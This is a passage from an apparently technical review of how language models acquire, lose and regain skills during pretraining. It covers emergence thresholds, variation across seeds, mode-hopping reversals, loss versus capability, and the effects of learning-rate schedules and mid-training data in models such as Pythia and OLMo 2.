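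The three basic logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least ten right at any one checkpoint, and roughly a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once over twenty checkpoints if its guesses vary independently. However, when Liu and colleagues required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, the mean correlation was still 0.79, so lucky guesses can't explain most of the agreement.

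### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends heavily on how "learned" is defined. For the nine models in the supplementary analysis, the mean correlation was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy. It fell to 0.53 when Liu and colleagues used half of each model's best score on the task as the threshold. With the same change, the correlation between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo 2 13B fell from 0.72 to 0.09.

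A relative threshold, such as half a model's best score, can be very low for a weak model. If a model never gets more than two out of 20 questions right, it reaches the threshold with a single correct answer, which it may get by chance early in training. A model with a best score of 19 has to get ten right. Liu and colleagues argue that only fixed thresholds show when a model can do a task.

That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but they also mix timing with difficulty. If every model scores poorly on a task, they will all reach the threshold late, even if most of their improvement came early. The correlation of 0.81 therefore shows that the timing of reliable performance is consistent across models, but it is weaker evidence that the timing of the underlying learning is. The comparison of BLiMP scores by Choshen and colleagues, described earlier, is more informative on this point,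 because two GPT-2 models were most similar when their average accuracy matched.

Checkpoint spacing also limits the result, because tasks that pass the threshold between the same two checkpoints get the same emergence point. Liu and colleagues report a gap of roughly 20 billion tokens between checkpoints, although about twenty checkpoints spread over 1 trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. In Pythia, induction heads, correct word forms and simple agreement all develop within the first 10 billion tokens, so either gap would hide their order.

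### Do composite tasks follow their components?

The composite task emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases (71%). It emerged before one component in 19 cases (weak inversions) and before both in three (strong inversions). Liu and colleagues don't explain how 38 composites produced 76 cases. All three strong inversions involved finding a first letter, possibly because the separate first-letter test can use a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words or names.

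Components usually emerge before the composite skill, but this order is weaker evidence of a dependency than it seems. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. The components then pass the 80% threshold and the composite doesn't, even if the model learned everything at the same moment. A composite that the model never learns also counts as following this order, since it can't have emerged before its components.

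Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks with similar internal activations have similar learning curves. For each task, they averaged the activations at the point where the model begins its answer, using only correctly answered prompts. They predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. After they excluded tasks with flat curves, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

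A high squared correlation is easy to get when most curves rise, because it doesn't measure how high they rise. When the prediction for OLMo 2 13B used only simple tasks, the squared correlation increased slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in predicted accuracy grew from 10 to 24 percentage points.

### How much does size change the timing?

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* shows the effect of size more clearly because its models all trained on the same mixture of eight algorithmic tasks, with frequent checkpoints. A task counted as acquired when accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. The table gives the training step at which models acquired seven of the tasks at medium difficulty.

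| Task | 405,000 parameters | 7.4 million | 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Copying | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Sorting | 1,100 | 900 | 500 |
| Deciding whether a sum of bits is odd or even | 900 | 3,700 | 900 |
| Adding | 5,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| Finding remainders | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Multiplying | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,400 |

The smallest and largest models learned the eight tasks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The largest model has roughly 370 times as many parameters but still needed about half as many steps to learn the three slowest tasks. Its peak learning rate was a third of the smallest model's, which may have slowed it down. The odd-or-even task was an exception, as its timing varied widely with no consistent trend.

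For some skills in ordinary language models, extra size makes even less difference. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four tasks. Two were subject–verb agreement and the Mary and John task. The other two tested whether a model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name, and whether it gives a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17".

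All models above 70 million parameters learned the pronoun task at about the same rate, as did all models above 160 million on the task involving years. On the Mary and John task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The 6.9 billion and 12 billion models were slower, with learning curves more like that of the 160 million model.

To see what was happening inside the models, Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. At each checkpoint, they estimated the importance of every connection between components and searched for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Across sizes up to 2.8B, the same kinds of attention heads appeared at similar points:

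- Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models.
- Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, formed at around the same time.
- Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the Mary and John task, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement in scores.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how quickly these heads form also limits how quickly large models learn the tasks. This fits the timing, but they didn't search for circuits in the 6.9B and 12B models because of the compute required, so they can't say why those models were slower. A window from 2 to 8 billion tokens also spans a factor of four and contains only about four Pythia checkpoints.

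The Pythia models share a batch size, sequence length and training text, so skills appearing at similar token counts within the family don't imply similar counts elsewhere. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for when induction heads form, which depends on batch size and sequence length but not on model size. The n-gram stages came in a consistent order across architectures, but not at consistent token counts.

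Different tests could explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that larger Pythia models tend to learn to copy sooner. Baherwani and colleagues required the right token to rank first in the whole vocabulary on a single prompt. In the Mary and John task, Tigges and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred one name to the other, averaged over 70 prompts. A small model could start to prefer the right name as early as a large one but take much longer to rank it first.

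Model size matters more for harder tasks. For example, only the two largest OLMo 2 models learned to compare countries by their true areas, and the larger of the two did so first.

### Ten runs of the same model

Van der Wal and colleagues examined the effect of chance by comparing ten PolyPythias runs at each of five model sizes. In nearly all the runs, accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to improve at around step 1,000, if it improved at all.

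Van der Wal et al. also trained linear probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment. Probe scores began to rise at about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The average correlation of scores between model sizes was 0.99. However, each correlation combined all seven properties and every checkpoint, so it would be high for any models that improve during training and score best on the same properties.

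The runs reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If the runs choose each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that early agreement is high because all the models start with the same wrong answers.

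They also looked for phases in the weights. They calculated statistics such as the size and spread of the weights at every checkpoint, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five successive states. The table shows when runs moved from one state to the next and how much this timing varied across seeds.

| Model | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
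| 14M | Step 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

Van der Wal and colleagues say in their discussion that the second and third changes happen before step 10,000, but in their measurements both happen after that step at every model size. The timing was very consistent in the small models but not in the 410M model, even when its two worst runs were excluded.

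Those two runs, seeds 3 and 4, were the only clear outliers among the 50. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Their weights had begun to develop differently long before that, entering one state early and never reaching the next. This wasn't a useful early warning, though, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

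Some of the consistency in timing may come from the shared learning-rate schedule. The probes' directions changed fastest around step 2,000, when the warm-up ended, and then more slowly as the learning rate fell. Runs with different schedules might reach the same phases at different steps.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

An average over seeds can describe a result that almost no run produced. Suppose that on some task a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 5%, and that larger models succeed more often:

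| Size of model | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but the most common score jumps between the medium and large models. A researcher who trained one model of each size might see a jump at any size, or see a smaller model succeed and a larger one fail.

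*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found this pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain width or depth, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. Successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so a single run per size would probably have overstated the smallest size that can learn the task.

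They found a similar split in language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took the finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the readout to random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions in the style of the MMLU exam. When 10% of the text was exam questions, the 0.5B runs fell into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and one at 25% or above. All the 1.5B runs scored around 25% or above.

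Since 25% is chance level, this split mainly separates models that can answer in the required format from those that can't. It is weaker evidence that subject knowledge depends on the seed.

Average accuracy can also jump. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves "will" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". The training questions fitted both rules. When the share of other sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%, average accuracy on questions that distinguish the two rules rose from near zero to about 80%, though some seeds still followed the simpler rule and scored 0%. At 90%, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while six-layer models applied one rule more consistently, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

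These experiments compare models at the end of training. They show that whether a model learns a skill can depend on chance, but they don't show how much chance affects when the skill emerges in runs that succeed.

### Does a skill appear at a particular loss?

Du and colleagues argue that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, whatever their size. When they plotted scores on 12 tests against loss for their 1.5B, 6B and 32B models, all three sizes fell on nearly the same curve for each test. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training, also followed these curves. On MMLU and the three other tests described earlier, scores began to rise when loss fell to about 2.2, and none of the 28 models had clearly gone below that.

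The overlap in scores between model sizes at the same loss is more important evidence than a strong correlation between loss and scores within one run, because both usually improve during training. Du and colleagues found broadly the same overlap in published results for LLaMA and Pythia, except that early in training, the 65B LLaMA model did worse than smaller models at the same loss.

The loss value of 2.2 doesn't transfer to other model families. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer. If another tokenizer produced tokens that were 25% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss of 2.75 per token instead of 2.2. A fair comparison needs the same test text and a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

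The choice of loss also matters. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tracked four sizes of transformer trained to predict interleaved numerical sequences. Larger models lowered their loss earlier, but late in training, loss on new sequences rose while loss on the training sequences kept falling. When a model trains on the same data many times, its training loss can therefore pass a threshold while its loss on new data moves away from it.

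Models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and architecture can have the same loss but different abilities. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254M model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text from four starting points. One started from random weights. The other three were first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data: logical derivations, bracket patterns, or simple algorithms such as sorting. They then selected the 17 tasks by Liu and colleagues on which at least one of the models reached 80% accuracy.

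| First trained on | Final loss (nats) | Average accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.414 | 77.3% |
| Algorithms | 2.406 | 76.8% |
| Bracket patterns | 2.405 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 2.405 | 87.4% |

The last two models had the same loss but differed by 7 points in accuracy. The model that started with logic also reached an average of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the one that started from random weights. Neither the loss nor the number of tokens was enough to predict when the models would learn these tasks. BLiMP scores differed much less, since all four models levelled off near 80% after 10 to 25 billion tokens.

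The runs with altered Qwen models support the same conclusion. Across 80 seeds, the training losses formed a single smooth cluster, while the losses on MMLU questions split into separate groups. Successful runs could still have had slightly lower training losses than failed ones, but any difference was too small to split the cluster.

The claim by Du and colleagues is therefore best treated as an approximation for models trained in similar ways. Models with the same average loss can differ in skills that affect few tokens, as they can in their knowledge of rare facts.

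### How a stable order can coexist with random timing

Skills can appear in a stable order even if every skill's timing is partly random, as long as they typically appear far apart. If chance can make a skill appear up to three times earlier or later than usual, one that typically appears after 1 billion tokens will always come before one that typically appears after 100 billion, but two that typically appear after 10 and 15 billion tokens will often swap order.

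A simple model shows how much this matters. Measure time in doublings of the number of tokens. Let T be the standard deviation of the tasks' typical emergence points, and R the standard deviation of the random shift that each task gets in each run. If the shifts are independent, the correlation between two runs' emergence points should be about

T² ÷ (T² + R²)

Suppose chance typically shifts each task's emergence time by a factor of two, so R is 1. The expected correlation is then 0.9 for a broad set of tasks with T equal to 3, but only 0.5 for a group of similar tasks with T equal to 1. A correlation of 0.81 across tasks as different as copying and multi-step arithmetic is therefore compatible with considerable randomness in when each task emerges.

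Averaging over prompts also hides randomness. Many of Liu and colleagues' translation and word-form tasks have more than 150 items, so a model can pass the threshold at a predictable time even if the items it gets right first are random. Baherwani and colleagues tested copying on single prompts, without this averaging, and the timing varied widely.

Liu and colleagues tested one run of each model, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between families is due to variation between seeds. If two runs of the same model also correlate at about 0.8, then differences in size, data and design add almost no further disagreement. Running the same tasks on the ten public runs of Pythia-410M would measure the variation between seeds, at least for a small model.

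## Does a skill stay once a checkpoint shows it?

Some skills last once a model has learned them, while others come and go between neighbouring checkpoints. Plain copying seems to last. Results are least stable on prompts where a superficial pattern suggests one answer and the task requires another. On one such test, a 32B model's accuracy fell from 81% to zero and recovered within 40 billion tokens.

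An emergence point records only the first success, so it describes the rest of training only if later checkpoints also succeed. Some search methods also work only if a skill stays once it appears. Baherwani and colleagues dated skills in Pythia by binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle checkpoint and discards half of the series. Suppose a model succeeds at checkpoints 40 to 50, fails from 51 to 90, and succeeds again from 91 to the last one, 154. The search finds a failure at checkpoint 77, discards everything before it and settles on 91, missing the first success at 40. Baherwani and colleagues report that their models did not revert to wrong answers.

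### Patterns that compete with the task

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for reversals in Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) and Apertus (8B and 70B). They used six kinds of prompt to tell whether a model was following a pattern or doing the task.

| Prompt | Answer from the pattern | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
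| Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then one that doesn't | 83 | 16 |
| Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Obviously true or false claims, then the surprising fact that Mercury's day is longer than its year | False | True |
| A bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more; what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 90 facts about Hitler that don't name him, then a question about his doctor | None set | Theo Morell |

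In every test except the last, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model couldn't fail just by phrasing its answer badly. They also left out mid-training, so the data mixture stayed the same.

On the third test, whose full version has 32 worked sums, Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such switches mode-hopping, and found them on all six kinds of prompt and in both model families. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the 32B model identified Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions varied between 20% and 95%. There were only five follow-up questions, each worth 20 percentage points, so that range is less precise than it looks.

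The 7B model was steadier on some tests only because it kept following the pattern. For example, it scored near zero throughout training when it had to count letters after a series of identical answers.

A checkpoint that failed one test often passed another. With swapped labels, scores on two collections of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on reviews were almost unrelated to scores on sorting texts by topic. Rewording the same reviews made little difference. The changes between checkpoints therefore seem fairly specific to the kind of text, though results on different datasets agreed more closely in the larger models.

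The switches may also affect what a model learns from later training. Wen and colleagues chose a checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B that did well across their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same extra training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint. This comparison covers only a handful of checkpoints.

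### Could the reversals be an artefact?

Wen and colleagues first considered ordinary evaluation noise as an alternative explanation. They scored ten common datasets the same way and found stable results. In an earlier version of the study, published as a blog post, they report that accuracy on the review and topic datasets stayed between 80% and 100% when the labels were correct. The models could evidently still read the texts and answer in the right format.

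Ordinary scores do fluctuate, but much less. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores of 1B models on ARC Challenge, a science test, spanned a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores in eight of nine task categories kept rising and falling throughout training, and larger models were not consistently steadier. In the last fifth of the 13B model's training, its average score on multiple-choice tests had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

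Answers to single questions were less stable than these averages. Nishida and colleagues found that the 13B model kept switching between correct and incorrect answers on many questions, even late in training. An answer can therefore reverse without a deliberately misleading prompt. The Olmo 3 result is unusual because nearly 500 questions failed together.

Thresholds were the second alternative. Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the swings remained. This shows that the models' predictions really changed, but a fairly small internal change could be enough. Suppose that the examples in a prompt favour the intended label by 3 nats, while the strength of the model's association between "smile" and "positive" varies across three checkpoints:

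| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the association (nats) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct labels: lead of the intended answer | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Correct labels: its probability | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Swapped labels: lead of the intended answer | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Swapped labels: its probability | 73% | 27% | 73% |

With correct labels, the two influences favor the same answer, so a shift in their balance doesn't change accuracy. With swapped labels, they favor opposite answers, and if every question were like this one, accuracy would go from 100% to 0% and back. Stable scores on common benchmarks therefore rule out general noise but don't show that the model switched to an entirely different method on the conflicting prompts. A plot of the log-odds between the two answers would show how far the balance had moved.

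The third alternative was that training makes the weights fluctuate, so that behaviour changes from one update to the next. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint for one more step on random pretraining text. The probabilities hardly changed, even at a very high learning rate. But the checkpoints in the example are 20 billion tokens apart, or about 2,400 updates at OLMo 2 32B's batch size, and tiny changes can add up over that many updates.

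Finally, they averaged the weights of five checkpoints along the fluctuating curve. If the weights were just scattered around a good solution, their average should be close to it. Averaging reduced the swings but did not remove them. Nishida and colleagues also found that averaging made ordinary scores steadier. The remaining explanation is a change that builds up over many updates and then reverses, though none of these checks identifies its cause.

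### The capacity hypothesis

Wen and colleagues propose that the circuits that do the real task compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training. The text in each stretch of training may determine which circuits dominate. On this view, small models keep relying on the shallow circuits, while larger ones have room for both but sometimes return to the shallow ones.

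They tested the role of the data by continuing to train an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint on three selections of pretraining text. One was random, one was text that had pushed the original run towards the pattern, and one was text that had pushed it towards the real task, as measured by the test with successive answers. The model kept switching when trained on the random text, but with each of the other two selections its behaviour settled in the intended direction.

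This is evidence that the training text can control the switching, at least for one test and one model. It reveals little about the role of capacity, because recent training text could also affect a model with spare capacity. It also doesn't explain why neighbouring stretches of the original run had such different effects. The developers had shuffled the data, so any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should have contained nearly the same mixture. For such small differences to matter, the model would have to be almost evenly split between the two answers.

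Wen and colleagues didn't identify the competing circuits, but they did compare accuracy with several measures of how complex a model's activations and gradients are. Even with the best layer picked for each measure, the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, and a random baseline reached 0.4.

### Competition in smaller models

Smaller models provide more direct evidence that one influence can displace another. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether they continued "Sue cried because" with "she". In one run, accuracy reached 94% by step 925 but was near zero by step 3,500. Accuracy on "Tom cried because" remained perfect, since the name and the general preference for "he" both lead to the correct pronoun. The loss curve showed no sign of the change.

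The pronoun rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories in which names and matching pronouns often occur close together. Li and Sreedhar also tested how the data affects another rule, the choice between "a" and "an", by changing correct uses of "an" in this corpus to "a". As they changed more of them, final accuracy fell steadily from 96% to zero. However, adding supporting examples to the web text did not reliably restore the pronoun rule.

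The pronoun rule also appeared early in public Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Models with at least 410 million parameters kept it. The smaller ones lost it permanently, whereas Olmo 3 repeatedly lost and regained its ability.

Accuracy on the Mary and John task falls temporarily during pretraining. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured how often Pythia models preferred "Mary", the correct name, to "John", which appears twice in the prompt. In the 160M model, accuracy started near 50%, fell to 32% at step 2,000, and later rose to nearly 100%. The nine other runs of this size had a similar dip. The loss on ordinary text fell throughout.

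Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the dip to attention heads that copied the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the models' preference shifted towards the right answer. A head that later suppresses the repeated name was still almost inactive. Transplanting its final weights into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the improvement seen by the end of training, depending on the model.

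This is much better evidence of competing mechanisms than a fluctuating score, but it doesn't show a model losing a skill. The models had been guessing before the dip, and even at the low point neither name was a likely next word. The 160M model gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%.

### Why copying seems to last

Baherwani and colleagues found no reversals in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Copying also lasted in much longer runs. Gao and Gao found that OLMo 2 1B and 7B ranked a repeated label first at every checkpoint tested, up to about 4 trillion tokens. They tested so few checkpoints, however, that they could have missed a brief failure.

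Conflicting cues are the most likely reason for the difference. Copying the repeated pattern gives the right answer in a plain copying task but the wrong one in the test where every example has the answer 83. A model can therefore keep its ability to copy throughout training while its score on the second test rises and falls as copying influences its answers less or more. Controls in two studies support this explanation, because models that failed with swapped labels or a girl's name still succeeded when both cues favored the same answer.

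The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Pythia models kept the pronoun rule that smaller ones lost, but Olmo 3 32B switched between passing and failing on some tests that the 7B model consistently failed. Size may determine which tests a model narrowly passes or fails, rather than how stable it is in general.

Olmo 3 also trained on far more text than Pythia. Longer training gives a model more opportunities to switch, although the pronoun rule shows that a reversal doesn't require it. Nobody has yet separated these explanations. One way would be to run the conflicting prompts on every Pythia checkpoint and plain copying prompts on the Olmo 3 checkpoints where the other tests failed.

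### Dating a skill that fluctuates

Different rules can give very different dates for the same curve. Here are invented scores for a model tested every 100 billion tokens, with a pass mark of 80%:

| Tokens (billions) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 10 | 82 | 20 | 84 | 86 | 83 | 30 | 85 | 88 | 90 |

The model first succeeds at 200 billion tokens, starts its first run of three successes at 400 billion, and passes every test from 800 billion onward. All three points are useful, because they mark when the model could first do the task, when it could do it fairly consistently, and when it stopped failing.

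- **Test neighbouring checkpoints.** A failure as short as the one in Olmo 3 could easily fall between two of the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues tested.
- **Require a run of successes, and choose its length with the test's noise in mind.** If a model passes 30% of the time at random, it will almost certainly pass at least once in twenty checkpoints. It has about a 31% chance of passing three times in a row at some point, but only a 3% chance of passing five times in a row.
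- **Use several prompts and report each one.** Include some where a superficial cue agrees with the right answer and some where it conflicts.
- **Measure the normal variation.** Heineman and colleagues recommend the standard deviation over a run's last checkpoints, divided by the mean score. Across benchmarks, it closely tracked the variation between runs with different seeds, and it requires no extra training.
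- **Fix the threshold in advance.** Relative thresholds are also sensitive to outliers. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a rule set at half of each run's highest score, which failed because of a single outlier late in training.
- **Keep the unsmoothed scores.** Smooth curves, like those of Chang and colleagues for single tokens, are sensible when the data are noisy, but they can also erase a real reversal.
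- **Report what happened after the date.** Give the share of later checkpoints that passed and the longest run of failures. An early date is no guarantee of stability: in the runs by Chang and colleagues, a token's age of acquisition had a correlation of only 0.14 with how much the model forgot it during training.

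## How much of a late jump comes from the learning rate or from new data?

The learning rate's share of a late jump depends on the skill. When Ai2 lowered OLMo 2 7B's learning rate to zero while still training it on the old data, the model made about 70% of the late gain it made with new data on a set of multiple-choice tests, but none of the gain in mathematics. The two causes also interact, so their shares aren't always fixed.

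### Three learning-rate schedules

After a short warm-up, developers usually lower the learning rate in one of three ways. A cosine schedule follows half a wave:

rate = floor + (peak − floor) × (1 + cos πu) ÷ 2

where u is the share of the schedule completed. A linear schedule follows a straight line. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it steeply at the end. The table gives each rate as a percentage of its peak, for a cosine with a floor of 10% and for two schedules that end at zero.

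| Share of the run completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 87% | 55% | 23% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Linear | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, proposed the third schedule in 2024. It lets developers take any checkpoint from the constant phase and finish it with a short decay, so they don't have to fix the length of the run in advance. Many also change the data when the decay begins.

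The learning-rate schedule alone can determine whether a late jump appears. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters on 1 trillion tokens under each of three schedules. The warmup-stable-decay run had a higher loss than the others while its learning rate was constant, then its loss dropped rapidly once the rate began to decay. All three runs finished with almost the same loss and similar benchmark scores, so the late drop did not mean that the warmup-stable-decay run had learned more than the others.

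### Why a lower rate reduces the loss

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and a loss of hw²/2, which is lowest when w is 0. The curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. Each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, hw + e, where e is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of s². With a learning rate of r, the weight after one step is

w − r(hw + e) = (1 − rh)w − re

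The first term pulls the weight towards zero, and the second pushes it in a random direction. Once the two balance, the variance V of the weight no longer changes from step to step:

V = (1 − rh)²V + r²s², so V = rs² ÷ (h(2 − rh))

The average excess loss is hV/2, or

rs² ÷ (2(2 − rh)) ≈ rs² ÷ 4 when rh is small

If h is 1 and s² is 4, the excess loss is 0.105 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.010 at a rate of 0.01, so cutting the rate tenfold removes about nine tenths of the excess. The loss falls because the weight, which was already centred on the minimum, strays less from it, not because the model has learned anything new about where the minimum is.

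This takes about 1/(2rh) steps. At the lower rate, that is 50 steps if h is 1, but 50,000 if h is 0.001. In such flat directions, a weight may also still be far from its minimum, in which case a lower rate slows its progress.

Kaiyue Wen and colleagues combined the two cases in 2024 by comparing the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides but move quickly downstream. When the rate falls, the weights settle near the river and the loss drops. On this account, the drop partly reveals progress that the model made much earlier.

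Walsh and colleagues trained 7B OLMo 2 models with peak learning rates of 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10⁻⁴ for 300 billion tokens, then lowered each rate to zero over another 50 billion. Before the decay, the models with higher rates eventually had higher loss, but their loss fell correspondingly more during the decay. All four finished with nearly the same loss, and their average scores on nine multiple-choice tests were between 62.5 and 64.1. The size of the drop in loss during annealing is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learned during it.

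The same result also shows a limit of the valley picture. If higher learning rates moved models downstream faster, they should have produced a clearly lower final loss, but only the lowest rate ended with a slightly higher loss. Both pictures assume a much simpler loss and optimizer than real training uses, and neither predicts which skills will improve.

### OLMo 2 before and after mid-training

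Walsh and colleagues set the cosine schedule for OLMo 2 7B to 5 trillion tokens but stopped it after about 3.9 trillion, when the learning rate was still around a fifth of its peak. They then lowered the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens, repeated this with the data in two other orders, and averaged the three sets of weights. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged the weights from three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. The 1B model had a single run of 50 billion tokens.

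More than 95% of the pretraining text came from the web. Mid-training used only the web pages that scored well on two quality classifiers, and added academic papers, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange questions and answers, instruction data (tasks written as requests with answers), and mostly synthetic mathematics.

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
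| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 26.1 → 51.3 | 72.6 → 79.8 | 88.7 → 90.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 31.9 → 43.7 | 53.0 → 62.9 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

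The 1B model gained as much as the larger ones without weight averaging. Before mid-training, its scores on MMLU and ARC Challenge were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Part of its gain may come from learning to answer by letter.

Mid-training can look like a sudden breakthrough on a learning curve. *How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on instructions for everyday procedures. The 7B model's score rose only from 7.1 to 10.4 over the last 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, then to 22.3 after mid-training.

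Walsh and colleagues compared possible data mixtures by running several 50-billion-token learning-rate decays from the same 7B checkpoint. The last column is based on 200 GSM8K questions.

| Data used during the decay | Multiple choice | Generated answers | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay (the starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Old pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
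| Filtered web, code and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Filtered web, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

With the old mixture, the model gained 4.4 points on multiple-choice tasks and 2.0 on MMLU, compared with 6.1 and 3.3 with the last mixture. On tasks that required generating an answer, it gained only 1.3 points, compared with 7.0, and it gained nothing on GSM8K. So annealing seems to explain most of the multiple-choice gain, while the large gains in mathematics needed different data.

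None of these runs kept the learning rate constant, so the effect measured with the old mixture reflects both the falling rate and 50 billion tokens of extra training. Those tokens added only 1.3% to the text the model had already seen, so the falling rate is probably the main cause.

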